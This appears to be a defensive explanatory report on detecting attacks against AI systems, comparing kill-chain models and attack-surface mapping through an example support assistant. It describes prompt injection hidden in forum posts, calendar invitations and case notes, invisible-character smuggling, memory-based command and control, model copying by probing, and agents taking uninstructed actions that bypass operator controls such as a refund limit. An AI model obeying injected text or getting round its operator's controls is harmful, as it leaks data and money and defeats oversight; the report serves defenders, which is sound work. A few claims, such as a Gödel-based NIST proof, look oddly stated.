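# Detecting attacks on AI systems early: attack surface, telemetry and abnormal model behaviour

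## What does it mean to detect an attack on an AI system early?

Companies and public bodies run AI systems that answer customers, read documents and carry out tasks for their users. Attackers target these systems to steal data or money, copy a model, use expensive computing power for free, or make a model misbehave. Detecting an attack early means noticing the traces it leaves while the attacker is still looking around or has only just got in. Most of the ideas for early detection come from ordinary computer security, where defenders have long watched networks for intruders.

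Defenders need detection because prevention sometimes fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the guidance that security teams follow. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their AI systems. Detection has had less attention than prevention, but some guidance exists. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, advise organisations to use specialised tools to search downloaded models for malicious code. The Oxford Martin School therefore somewhat overstates the gap in *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection*, which describes a good deal of research on preventing attacks on AI systems but no specific methods for detecting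 that someone has compromised one.

### A support assistant and the ways into it

A company that sells kitchen appliances online might have a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the company's application searches a document store, which holds product manuals, the returns policy and notes from old support cases, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers call this step retrieval. The application then sends the input to an AI gateway, a server that holds the company's secret key for the model provider and forwards requests to the provider. The model runs on the provider's computers and sends back either an answer or a request to use one of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. Because the model can act through these tools, the assistant is a simple agent.

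An attacker can target each of these parts. NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The chat window is one such point because anyone on the internet can type there. The document store is another. If a stranger can get a sentence into the notes of an old support case, retrieval may later add it to the model's input, and the model may follow it as an instruction (a prompt injection). The attack surface also includes the gateway's administrator login page and third-party dependencies, and the refund tool's account with a payment service.

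Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, sort the points of attack into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. In the example, the provider manages the model and the hardware it runs on, while the company manages its documents, gateway and tools, so neither can monitor the whole attack surface. Smith and Ingram point out that an ordinary break-in to the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature, if the attacker can reach the computers involved. Stealing the provider key from the gateway is an attack on an AI system, even though the model behaves normally.

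To notice any of this, the company needs telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. The gateway can log every request, the document store can log who added which file, and the tools can log each lookup and refund. The company can use these records to work out a baseline, a description of normal activity. Suppose the assistant issues about 30 refunds on an ordinary weekday, and the only outside address the gateway connects to is the provider's. Thirty refunds in one hour would then be an anomaly. Someone may have found a way to make the model issue refunds it shouldn't, or customers may be returning a batch of kettles with a faulty switch.

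A rule that monitors the refund count can turn the anomaly into an alert, a message that something needs checking. Alerts go to the security operations centre, the team that investigates and responds to them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to handling incidents, distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is anything observable that involves a computer, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident is a narrower category, covering occurrences that actually or imminently endanger information or systems without lawful authority, or that break or are about to break a law or security policy. The team declares an incident only when the evidence meets criteria that the organisation has already defined,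 so the thirty refunds may never be declared one.

### The kill chain

An attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can look for each of them. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, gives the best-known description of these steps. It deals with well-funded groups that try for years to break into the same organisations to steal secrets. It divides a computer intrusion into seven phases and calls the sequence a "kill chain", a term from US military doctrine for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The right-hand column below applies the phases to an invented attack on the appliance company's gateway.

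| Phase | What the attacker does | At the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Scans the internet for gateways of a certain make and finds the company's |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) together with a remote-access program | Prepares a malicious request on a computer elsewhere |
| Delivery | Transmits the package to the target | Sends the request to the gateway |
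| Exploitation | Triggers the flaw so that the attacker's code runs | Makes the gateway execute a command |
| Installation | Installs the remote-access program in order to stay | Adds a program that starts again whenever the server does |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the victim's machine to a server the attacker controls | Has the gateway contact an unfamiliar address every few minutes |
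| Actions on objectives | Pursues the original goal, most often stealing data | Copies the provider key and the customers' conversations |

Early detection means noticing an attack during reconnaissance, delivery or first exploitation, before the attacker gains lasting access or achieves their goal. In the table, the early stages end with exploitation, just before installation. Weaponization is also an early stage, but defenders can't see it happen, and analysts usually learn about it only by taking the delivered package apart.

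Hutchins and colleagues listed ways to detect an attacker in every phase. Website visit statistics can reveal reconnaissance, an attentive employee can spot a suspicious delivery, monitoring software on a machine can catch an exploit, and audit logs can show what an intruder did in the last phase. Their central argument is that the attacker has to get through every phase, so a defender who blocks one of them stops the attack. They disagreed with the view, often heard in security, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one hole and defenders have to close them all. Even a brand-new exploit gains an attacker little if the defender already recognises some other part of the operation.

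The argument has limits. Blocking one phase ends one attempt, and a persistent attacker will try again. It also helps less when an attack has few phases. A customer who persuades the support assistant to pay an undeserved refund delivers the attack, exploits the model and reaches the goal in a single message, with nothing to install. (Researchers have since drawn up kill chains for AI systems in particular.)

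Hutchins and colleagues argue that defenders can counter a persistent attacker by reconstructing each intrusion they detect. Suppose the appliance company first notices an intrusion when its gateway contacts the unfamiliar address. By then the attacker has completed five phases. If the security team only deletes the remote-access program, the attacker could return the same way with a different one. The team should also work backwards to find which request carried the exploit, where it came from, and whether that address had scanned the gateway beforehand. Each answer gives the team something to look for earlier in the chain next time. If analysts cannot reconstruct how an attack got in, they cannot expect to stop the next one at that stage.

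The same applies to attacks that fail. When a filter blocks a malicious email, analysts should still open the attachment in a safe place to find out what it would have done, because the next copy may come by a route the filter does not cover.

For example, on 3 March 2009 five people received an email about an aerospace conference that appeared to come from a real employee of the professional body involved. The attached PDF carried a remote-access program and exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented but not yet patched. Lockheed Martin's response team caught it. The next day a second email arrived from the same sending address with the same exploit and program, but its sender had connected to the webmail service from a new IP address. The team blocked that email too and noted the new IP address.

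The third email, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". Its PowerPoint attachment exploited a flaw that Microsoft acknowledged only ten days later and patched in May. But the sender had used the IP address from the second email, and the attachment contained the same remote-access program as before. The team stopped the attack on delivery.

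An IP address is poor evidence by itself, but this one became a good early sign because the team had studied the previous attack. However, Hutchins and colleagues chose this case themselves, and it involves one attacker who kept reusing the same tools. An attacker who changed everything between attempts would have left the team with much less evidence.

Defenders of AI systems also have to decide what to record about an attack. The 2009 team could record indicators of compromise, or traces that point to a known attack, such as addresses, file hashes and sender names. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a comparable collection for attacks on AI systems should contain, and reports gaps and quality problems in the existing resources. It also discusses how to measure the similarity between a recorded indicator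 and a new AI artifact, since an exact match may not be enough. Similarity matters for the support assistant because an attacker can reword a malicious sentence in a document far more easily than rebuild a remote-access program.

### Why early signs are weak

The earlier a defender notices an attack, the less harm the attacker has done, but the weaker the evidence that anything is wrong. In the gateway example, the company has lost nothing when a stranger scans the gateway, but researchers and search engines also scan the internet. A malformed request is more suspicious, though it may come from a broken program. If the server regularly contacts an unknown address, that is hard to explain innocently, but by then the attacker controls the server. When customers' conversations turn up for sale, the attack is clear, but the data has already been stolen.

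Nelson and colleagues describe the same trade-off in NIST's guide: signs may become more obvious later in an attack, when its impact may also be much larger. They still tell organisations to aim to detect attacks in the earlier stages.

Some attacks give no early sign. The 2012 edition of the NIST guide, as Rapid7 (2017) summarises it, distinguished precursors, which are signs that an incident may happen, from signs that one is happening or has already happened. For example, web server log entries from a vulnerability scanner are a precursor. According to the summary, response teams rarely see a precursor before an actual incident.

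A port scan checks which of a computer's network connections are open, and security people had long assumed that attackers start with one. *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors* (Panjwani, Tan and colleagues, 2005) tested this assumption with 48 days of data from two target computers on a busy network. Internet News reported in *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005) that port scans came before only 5 percent of the attacks, and that more than half of the attacks had no scan of any kind before them.

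Those numbers are rough because the researchers classified connections by size alone. They counted fewer than five data packets as a port scan, five to 12 as a vulnerability scan, and more than 12 as an attack. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Computerwoche's *Port scans don't always precede network hacks* that the content of a connection matters far more than its size. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 could attack with a single packet, which the researchers' method would have counted as a scan. The figures also describe ordinary computers two decades ago. Still, the basic finding is plausible, because a program that tries the same exploit on every address it can reach doesn't need to scan first, and a defender who waits for reconnaissance will miss it.

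The 5 percent also measures only the share of attacks that followed a port scan. A defender who has just seen a scan wants to know what share of scans lead to an attack, and that share could be tiny even if every attack began with a scan.

The volume of telemetry makes weak signs harder to use. Lockheed Martin (2015) recorded 1.75 billion sensor events and 30 million emails a day across a company of 118,000 employees. A rule that fired on one event in a million would have produced 1,750 alerts a day, nearly all of them false if attacks were rare. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use software to filter events down to a number people can examine.

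Defenders can improve these odds by combining signs. Nelson and colleagues recommend collecting logs from many sources and linking related entries. A scan of the gateway, an odd question to the assistant about its tools, and a failed administrator login each mean little alone. If all three come from one address within an hour, they justify a call to whoever runs the gateway. Outside information helps too, because a report from another victim can make a harmless-looking address suspicious, as the second email did in 2009.

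The company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak sign of an attack, it might record more detail or ask the user for their password again, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would want much stronger evidence before switching off the assistant.

AI systems also complicate the trade-off because their faults are harder to interpret. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes AI's behaviour as more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and its vulnerabilities as harder to diagnose. Attackers may also have different goals. Smith and Ingram expect some to slow a system down, flood it with false positives or make its answers less accurate, all of which can look like an ordinary malfunction. The theft of a database leaves clear evidence by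 the end of the attack, but if a support assistant becomes slightly worse at its job, the company may be unsure whether it was attacked even after the attacker has succeeded.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and defence with AI

A draft by Megas and colleagues separates three subjects that go by names like "AI security". The first is the security of AI systems, including the data and infrastructure they depend on. The second is attackers' use of AI, for example to write convincing malicious emails. The third is defenders' use of AI, for example to sort through alerts in a security operations centre. NIST has since renamed the draft the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence") and kept the same division.

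This report covers only attacks that target AI systems. If a criminal uses a language model to write a fraudulent email to the appliance company's accountant, the attack is outside the report's scope because its target is not an AI system. Using the same model to write a document that misleads the support assistant is within scope, because the assistant is an AI system. A model that sorts alerts for the company's security team is used for defence, but it is also an AI system that someone could attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

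Sometimes an AI system does harm without any attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This can be hard to determine at the moment of detection. If the support assistant gets around its refund limit, the payment log shows the same entry whether the model followed a stranger's hidden instruction or acted unprompted. To tell the two apart, the company has to know what text was in the model's input at the time.

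## What stages does an attack on an AI system pass through?

The 2011 kill chain describes break-ins in which an attacker gets a program to run on the victim's computer. An attack on a model may need only a sentence in a document or a long series of ordinary-looking questions, so researchers and companies have adapted the chain for AI systems several times since 2017. Their versions differ in which stage comes first, and therefore in where a defender should expect the earliest sign of an attack.

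### Nguyen's chain and MITRE's catalogue

In *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, an early adaptation, Nguyen (2017) kept the seven phases of the 2011 kill chain and worked out what each would involve if the target were a machine-learning model. Security operations centres use the models he considered to separate hostile network traffic from normal traffic, so the attacker usually wants hostile traffic to pass as normal.

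During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what kind of model the defenders use, perhaps from an insider or a related open-source product. In weaponization, the attacker prepares a small set of test inputs (probes) and a program that adjusts them as the model changes. In delivery, the attacker sends a first wave of probes close to the model's decision border, where its answers are least certain. Analysts may respond by loosening the model's settings. During exploitation, the attacker sends a fuller set of probes and trains a copy of the model on the answers. In installation, the attacker poisons the model by sending coordinated inputs meant to teach it the wrong lesson. The last two phases resemble those of an ordinary intrusion, except that the intrusion can now get past the model.

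Nguyen advised splitting the probes into small attempts that seem unrelated, to avoid early detection. Defenders who read their log one query at a time will see nothing odd. Nguyen also pointed out that an attack need not make the model less accurate. An attacker can feed the model borderline cases until the analysts who check its alerts are worn out.

Nguyen trained IBM's online image-recognition demo to tell cats, which stood for normal traffic, from lionesses, which stood for attacks. Nguyen then sent it 12 new pictures and used its labels and confidence scores to build a second model that predicts the first one's answers. An attacker could test pictures of bobcats and cheetahs on the second model before risking them on the first. The attacker would then keep sending pictures that the first model rates at about 50 percent, hoping that analysts retune it to accept them. Nguyen's demonstration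 involved no analysts or detector, so it doesn't show how visible such an attack would be.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, took a different approach with ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, which draws on real attacks and realistic demonstrations. A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something, and a technique is a way of doing it. ATLAS has 16 tactics:

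- reconnaissance, resource development, initial access and AI model access
- execution, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion
- credential access, discovery, lateral movement and collection
- AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact

The ATLAS list runs roughly from the start of an attack to its end, but an attacker need not follow that order or use every tactic. Two of the tactics are specific to AI. AI model access covers the levels of access an attacker can gain to the model, from sending queries over the internet to holding a copy of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). AI attack staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

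The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 edition. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 edition, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and EC-Council, a security training company, has since counted 57 case studies. MITRE also grades techniques by evidence, so defenders can tell those that have worked only in a laboratory from those that attackers have used. A catalogue of this size is good for looking up an attack, but a short chain of stages is easier to use when a team must decide quickly where to put its first few detectors.

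### NVIDIA's chain and a poisoned forum post

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) divides an attack on an AI application into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It also includes a loop that applies to agents. Its guiding principle is to assume that prompt injection will happen.

NVIDIA illustrates the stages with a hypothetical attack on an application that answers questions from a vector database, a document store that finds passages by similarity of meaning. The database contains valuable internal documents protected by access controls, and the attacker wants to read them.

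In the recon stage, an attacker finds out how outside text can reach the model, what tools and software libraries the application uses, and where its safeguards are. In this example, the attacker first reads public documentation, which leaves no useful trace because anyone might read it. The attacker then tries odd inputs and provokes error messages, and learns that the application also collects comments from a public developer forum and fails to remove certain invisible characters that the model can read. (Hiding text in such characters is called ASCII smuggling.) This testing should leave a cluster of errors and strange inputs from one account or address in the application's log.

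Poisoning means putting malicious text somewhere the model will later read it. The attacker writes a forum post containing an invisible instruction, and a program that gathers new posts copies it into the database. The forum records who posted and when, and the gathering program can log the copy. The stored text is also evidence, since few legitimate posts contain long runs of invisible characters. NVIDIA recommends watching for sudden surges of new data, very frequent contributors and text with unusual embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its meaning). A single post from a new account would not trigger the first two checks.

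The model is hijacked when it follows the attacker's instruction, which happens only when a different user asks about the topic of the post. Retrieval then adds the post to the model's input along with internal documents, and the model encodes those documents into a web address in its answer. To see this, the company needs a record of the model's complete input and output, because a log of only what the user typed would show an employee's harmless question. Even in a complete record, the event is still logged under the victim's account.

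Persistence takes the attacker no further effort in this case, because the post stays in the database and any related question can trigger it again. A log of which documents went into each answer would let the company find the post, remove it and work out whose answers it affected.

The impact comes when the user's browser displays the answer and automatically contacts the attacker's address in it, sending the encoded documents with the request. Because the request starts on the user's computer, it won't appear in the network logs of the company's servers. NVIDIA suggests a content security policy, a set of rules about which addresses a web page may contact. Browsers can report violations to the site's owner, so the policy can detect these requests as well as block them.

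The attacker interacts directly with the application only during reconnaissance. The later stages run through a forum, a copying program, another user and that user's browser. If the company misses the odd inputs during reconnaissance, it can no longer catch this attacker by monitoring their activity in the application. It has to examine the text entering the database and the model's answers.

The example leaves out the loop for agents because its application always runs the same steps in the same order. An agent that plans its own steps gives the attacker more options, because once hijacked it can poison further documents, change its own goals, or fetch new instructions from the attacker each time it starts a new round of work. NVIDIA advises watching for agents that depart from the expected course of a task, gain new permissions or open unusual resources.

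### Promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides promptware attacks into seven stages. *Promptware* is the paper's term for text, images or audio that make a language model carry out malicious actions, much as malware makes a computer do so. The first version, in January, had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. The February version added reconnaissance and command and control.

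Initial access is the prompt injection, which is complete once the malicious text is in the model's input. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do things it was trained or instructed by its operator to refuse. In the third step, reconnaissance, the injected text makes the model examine its environment, such as the files it can open and the tools it can use. Persistence keeps the injected instruction active after the conversation ends. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions later. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other users, applications or devices. The last step is carrying out the attacker's original goal.

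An attack on Google Assistant shows how some of the steps fit together. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe it in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*. The researchers behind the attack hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, and it later opened Zoom and streamed the victim's camera. The attack used delayed tool invocation, in which the injected text tells the model to act only after some later event, such as the user saying thanks. A monitor that checks each exchange separately would find a strange calendar entry in one and an unexplained Zoom call in another, but would have no way to connect them.

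This chain differs from the others most in where it places reconnaissance. In the 2011 chain and in NVIDIA's, reconnaissance happens before the attacker gets in, whereas in the promptware chain it happens inside the system, after the injection and the jailbreak have both worked. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email and the assistant starts listing its tools and stored files. A defender who notices this may still be in time to prevent any harm, but the injection has already succeeded, so the first visible sign appears when the attack is already under way.

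Some of this is a difference in terminology. ATLAS has separate tactics for reconnaissance, which comes before a break-in, and discovery, which means exploring the system afterwards. Promptware's third step is closer to discovery. Someone still has to do the reconnaissance, and Brodt and colleagues say that in many attacks the prompt's author has planned every later step in advance for a particular application. When the target is a widely sold assistant, the attacker can do this work using their own account. The victim's logs will then contain no trace of it, although the assistant's provider may have a record.

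Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Only one, a demonstration from August 2024, used the prompt for reconnaissance. Two involved command and control through the model itself. In one of these, researchers stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new commands from GitHub pages. Machines at many companies contact GitHub all day, so monitoring for unfamiliar addresses would not have caught this attack. In several other cases, the prompt made an agent install ordinary malware, which ordinary security software then had a chance of detecting.

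Persistence was much more common, with 17 cases. It takes two forms, which leave different evidence. A malicious email or document has no effect until someone asks a question that makes the application retrieve it. A poisoned entry in an assistant's long-term memory affects every later conversation. In both forms the text stays in storage, where a defender can still find it weeks later.

The number of steps per attack grew over the period. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more steps, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 did. No case had more than five. Nearly all the cases were demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to show more elaborate attacks each year, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do.

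Some attackers give plenty of warning. In November 2024, Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet in a public game, transferred about $47,000 to a player on the 482nd attempt, after 481 failures that anyone reading its messages could have seen. But players were meant to attack Freysa, whereas an attacker who hides text in a forum post or an invitation does not need to make failed attempts where the victim can see them.

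### The chains side by side

The table below matches the stages by what the attacker is doing. The matches are rough. For example, Nguyen's exploitation phase includes copying the model, but the two newer chains have no stage for that. The last column gives the component that could record each stage, if its owner has switched on logging.

| What the attacker does | Nguyen | NVIDIA | Brodt and colleagues | Where a record could exist |
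|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the target from outside | Reconnaissance | Recon | No stage | Web server, gateway and chat logs, if the attacker touches the target's own system |
| Prepares the attack | Weaponization | No stage | No stage | Usually only the attacker's own computers |
| Gets malicious input to the model | Delivery | Poison | Initial access | Chat log, document store, log of newly added documents |
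| Gets the model to comply | Exploitation | Hijack | Privilege escalation | Complete record of the model's input and output |
| Looks around from inside | Exploitation | No stage | Reconnaissance | Model output, log of tool calls |
| Stays | Installation | Persist | Persistence | Document store, assistant's memory, history of training data |
| Sends new orders | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | Command and control | Network log, log of pages the agent fetched |
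| Spreads | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | Lateral movement | Outgoing messages, logs of connected applications |
| Reaches the goal | Action | Impact | Actions on objective | Tool and payment logs, the user's browser |

No single component appears in every row, and several of the records belong to somebody other than the company under attack.

### Do attacks follow the stages?

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied the order of events in 89 machine learning attack scenarios, drawn from research papers, a public database of AI incidents, and ATLAS. Reconnaissance and attack staging were the two common entry points. The shortest common sequences had two steps, from staging to either impact or exfiltration (getting data out). The longest ran from reconnaissance through resource development, model access and staging to impact.

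Tidjon and Khomh could work out the steps for only 37 of the 89 scenarios, so the study offers less evidence on their order than the total suggests. Of those 37, 16 began with staging and 11 with reconnaissance. Staging was also the most frequent tactic overall, with 30 occurrences. Its frequency is discouraging for early detection because attackers can do most of their staging on their own machines.

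The sources of the scenarios explain part of the pattern. Ten of the 15 scenarios from ATLAS began with reconnaissance, but only one of the 14 from research papers did. A researcher who writes a paper about fooling an image classifier typically already has the classifier, so needs no reconnaissance. The incident database also contributed some odd cases, including poachers who got past a wildlife park's security system and criminals who cloned a company director's voice, which is an attack with AI rather than on it. Defenders today therefore can't use the study to estimate how often reconnaissance comes first, but the order varied a great deal even among these few dozen cases.

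Attackers also repeated steps in an attack on several online translation services, where they prepared inputs, used them, then prepared and used more. In the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages, model access came before initial access because anyone could talk to Tay from the start. The case of a misconfigured server at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI has only one step.

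Several stages can also occur in a single request, as with the support assistant's undeserved refund. Schneier and colleagues describe two attacks, the calendar invitation and a self-copying email, as demonstrations of the promptware chain, but both lack reconnaissance and command and control.

Poisoning causes a different problem because it can happen long before there is anything to monitor. Suppose an attacker slips false examples into a public dataset in March, and the appliance company downloads it in June to train an assistant that it launches in October. The attack took place on somebody else's website, seven months before the first customer used the assistant. The company's earliest record is the June download, which looks like any other. Nguyen, by contrast, placed poisoning fifth, after the attacker has probed and copied a model that is already in use. Both orders are possible,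 so it is hard to use the stage number to measure how early a detection is.

These objections are serious for a chain that claims to predict an attacker's next step, but Brodt and colleagues don't claim that theirs does. They offer it as an aid to structured thinking and write that attackers may skip, merge or combine stages, or carry them out at the same time. On this view, a chain is a checklist for placing detectors. For each stage, the company asks which component would hold a record, whether that record exists and whether anyone would look at it. The answers are useful even if no attacker ever follows every stage in order.

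The checklist also works for the one-message refund. The message, the model's request to use the refund tool and the payment are three separate records, even if they are a second apart, and a detector can examine each one. NVIDIA recommends checking every tool call against the user's original request, and such a check can stop the payment. But the company has less time to respond. Hutchins and colleagues could learn from one email and block the next because the attacker took days between attempts. When all the stages happen within a second, no analyst can intervene between them, so software has to decide whether to allow the tool call before it runs.

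A company with limited money might start with the stages that most attacks share. All 36 of the promptware cases had an initial access step and a final action, which is a reason to put detectors where text enters the model and where tool calls leave it. The initial access step is present by definition, since Brodt and colleagues only count attacks that begin with a prompt. A company can also use the checklist to find missing defences. When Brodt and colleagues sorted the available defences by stage, they found many against injection and jailbreaking, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

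A company's choice of chain determines which attacks its checklist covers. Brodt and colleagues deliberately leave out conventional software exploits that don't involve prompts. If the appliance company used only their list, it would put no detector on the gateway's administrator page, where an intruder could steal the provider key without prompting the model. If it used only the 2011 list, it would probably guard the gateway well but never inspect the notes from old support cases.

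## How do defenders find out what is exposed?

A company can only put detectors on components that it knows about. Security teams call the search for those components, and for the ways into them, attack-surface mapping. It takes five steps:

1. List the models, gateways, data stores, agents, tools and keys.
2. Draw how data flows between them.
3. Mark every point where a stranger's text or traffic can enter.
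4. Trace what an attacker could reach from each component.
5. Rank the resulting paths, so that the worst get attention first.

A list made from memory usually has gaps, and comparing it with the five groups that Smith and Ingram use, from models to hardware, can help find them. Listing every copy of a model separately also helps. According to Smith and Ingram, engineers often convert models to smaller versions that run on cheaper hardware, and attackers can exploit the conversion to change how a model behaves.

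### Mapping the support assistant

The appliance company's engineers would start with the parts they remember: the chat window, the document store, the gateway, the provider's model and the two tools. They would then add the provider key, the password for the order database and the login for the payment service.

Drawing the data flows reveals a component that nobody listed, a small program that copies closed support cases into the document store every night. Those cases contain customers' emails, so a stranger can get text into the store by writing to customer service. The order-lookup tool also carries untrusted text, because it passes the whole order to the model, including delivery instructions typed by the customer.

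| Component | What a stranger can put in | What an attacker could reach from it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Login attempts, if its administrator page is on the internet | The provider key and every customer's conversation | 1 |
| Chat window | Any message | The model, then the refund tool and the payment service | 2 |
| Document store | Sentences in an email that becomes a case note | The model, during other customers' conversations | 3 |
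| Order-lookup tool | Delivery instructions | The model, and other people's orders if the tool doesn't check who is asking | 4 |
| Software libraries | A malicious update | Everything on the application's server | 5 |
| Refund tool | Nothing directly | The payment service | Paths 2 to 4 can end here |

The ranking is a judgement about how easily a stranger could get in and how much they could gain. A malicious library update could do more damage than anything else in the table, but the attacker would first have to compromise somebody else's project. The gateway comes first because an attacker needs only one successful login, which some gateways make very easy. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a study by the cloud security company Wiz of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway. Wiz found 3,074 gateways on the internet, and 294 of them accepted "sk-1234", the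 example administrator key. This exposed the provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, opened a way into the owner's cloud account.

### Where the list comes from

The company's cloud provider keeps an inventory of the servers, databases and AI services that the company rents. Checking it is the quickest way to find the gateway's server and the document store. The inventory leaves out accounts with other providers, computers in the office and, usually, the programs running inside a rented server.

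Some security companies sell tools that look inside the servers as well. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) draws on hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. At least 81 percent used AI services that a cloud provider manages, and at least 90 percent ran AI software themselves. These figures describe the environments that Wiz can see into, presumably its customers', and companies that pay for cloud security may use more AI than others. Wiz calls the figures lower bounds and warns against reading them as a measure of adoption worldwide. (The web page where Wiz offers the report says that 90 percent run their own models, but the report's figure for models is 63 percent.)

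Code and dependency scans search the company's own programs for AI libraries, calls to model providers and keys left in the code. At the appliance company, they would find both tools and the connection to the gateway. The scans can't examine products the company bought without the source code, and they miss settings an administrator changes later on a web page.

An AI bill of materials can help with bought products. It lists the models in a product, their versions, origins and training data, and the software they depend on. Many companies could use one. Among the organisations in Wiz's data that ran their own models, 68 percent got at least some of them inside other companies' software, and 18 percent got all of them that way. The appliance company could learn from a bill of materials that its new warehouse software contains a language model. But the supplier has to write it honestly and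 keep it current, and it doesn't cover which keys the customer later gave the model or whether somebody put the model on the internet.

Network records show which outside addresses the company's computers contact, and DNS records show which names they look up. If a marketing laptop contacts a model provider every day, someone in that department probably uses a tool that nobody listed. These records miss employees who work from home on their own connection. They also miss AI features that a supplier adds to a website the staff already use, because the computers still look up the same name.

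Staff often adopt AI tools without asking anyone, which security people call shadow AI. Wiz reports that developers usually choose coding assistants themselves instead of getting them from a central team. In its 2025 survey, 87 percent of respondents said they used AI services, and 25 percent didn't know which ones were running in their environment. Expense claims and card statements can reveal some of these tools, since a monthly charge from an AI company is easy to search for, but they don't show free tools or tools that employees pay for themselves.

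A scan from outside shows what an attacker can see without an account, but only on the ports (numbered network connections) it checks. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, examined exposed copies of Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computers. It found more than a quarter of them on a port other than the usual one, so a scan of only the usual port would have missed them.

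Scanners can try every address in the older IPv4 system, but the newer IPv6 system has far too many. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) describes a search of devices at the edge of IPv6 networks, mostly routers, which confirmed one exposed Ollama server. The researchers concluded that they needed evidence from the software and the model, as well as an open port, to identify such a server.

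External scans can't find a server that is reachable only from the local network, but an attacker may still be able to reach it. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Windows set-up in which NVIDIA's agent software, NemoClaw, relies on an Ollama server that requires no login. If an employee opens a malicious web page, the attacker can switch the page's domain name to a local address, so that the browser sends the page's requests to the Ollama server (DNS rebinding). The attacker could then plant lasting instructions in the model.

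The security team should compare the sources because they have different gaps. If an expense claim mentions a transcription service that appears in no other source, the team can ask the employee who filed the claim about it.

### Paths that a network scan can't show

A network scan of the support assistant would show the application connecting to the gateway and the tools connecting to their services. It wouldn't show that a sentence in a customer's email can lead to a refund. That path exists because the model reads the sentence and has permission to use the refund tool.

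Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) map the attack surface of agents in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They screened about 100 works and read about 40 in full. They single out two boundaries, one where outside text enters the model's input and one where the model's output reaches a tool. They think operators should assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, so something else has to check the model's requests before they take effect.

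The survey also lists the parts whose compromise would undermine the whole system: the model's weights, the operator's instructions, the software that runs and restricts the tools, the store of keys, and the process that fills a private document store. By that standard, the appliance company's nightly copying program is one of its most sensitive components.

Dehghantanha sorts the ways in under eight headings: prompts and other content, the indexing of documents, their retrieval, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents, and the supply chain. Attackers combine these, and the survey describes five typical paths. At the appliance company they would look like this:

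- **Direct prompt to tool:** a customer talks the model into an undeserved refund.
- **Outside content to tool:** a case note tells the model to issue the refund while it is helping somebody else.
- **One tool to another:** the lookup tool reveals another customer's order number, and the refund tool accepts it.
- **Poisoned documents to answer:** someone plants a false returns policy, and the assistant repeats it weeks later.
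- **Agent to agent:** this path appears only if the company adds a second agent, such as one that runs the warehouse and reads the assistant's messages.

Memory would add more paths. If the assistant kept notes about customers between conversations, the map would need an arrow from each conversation to the later ones.

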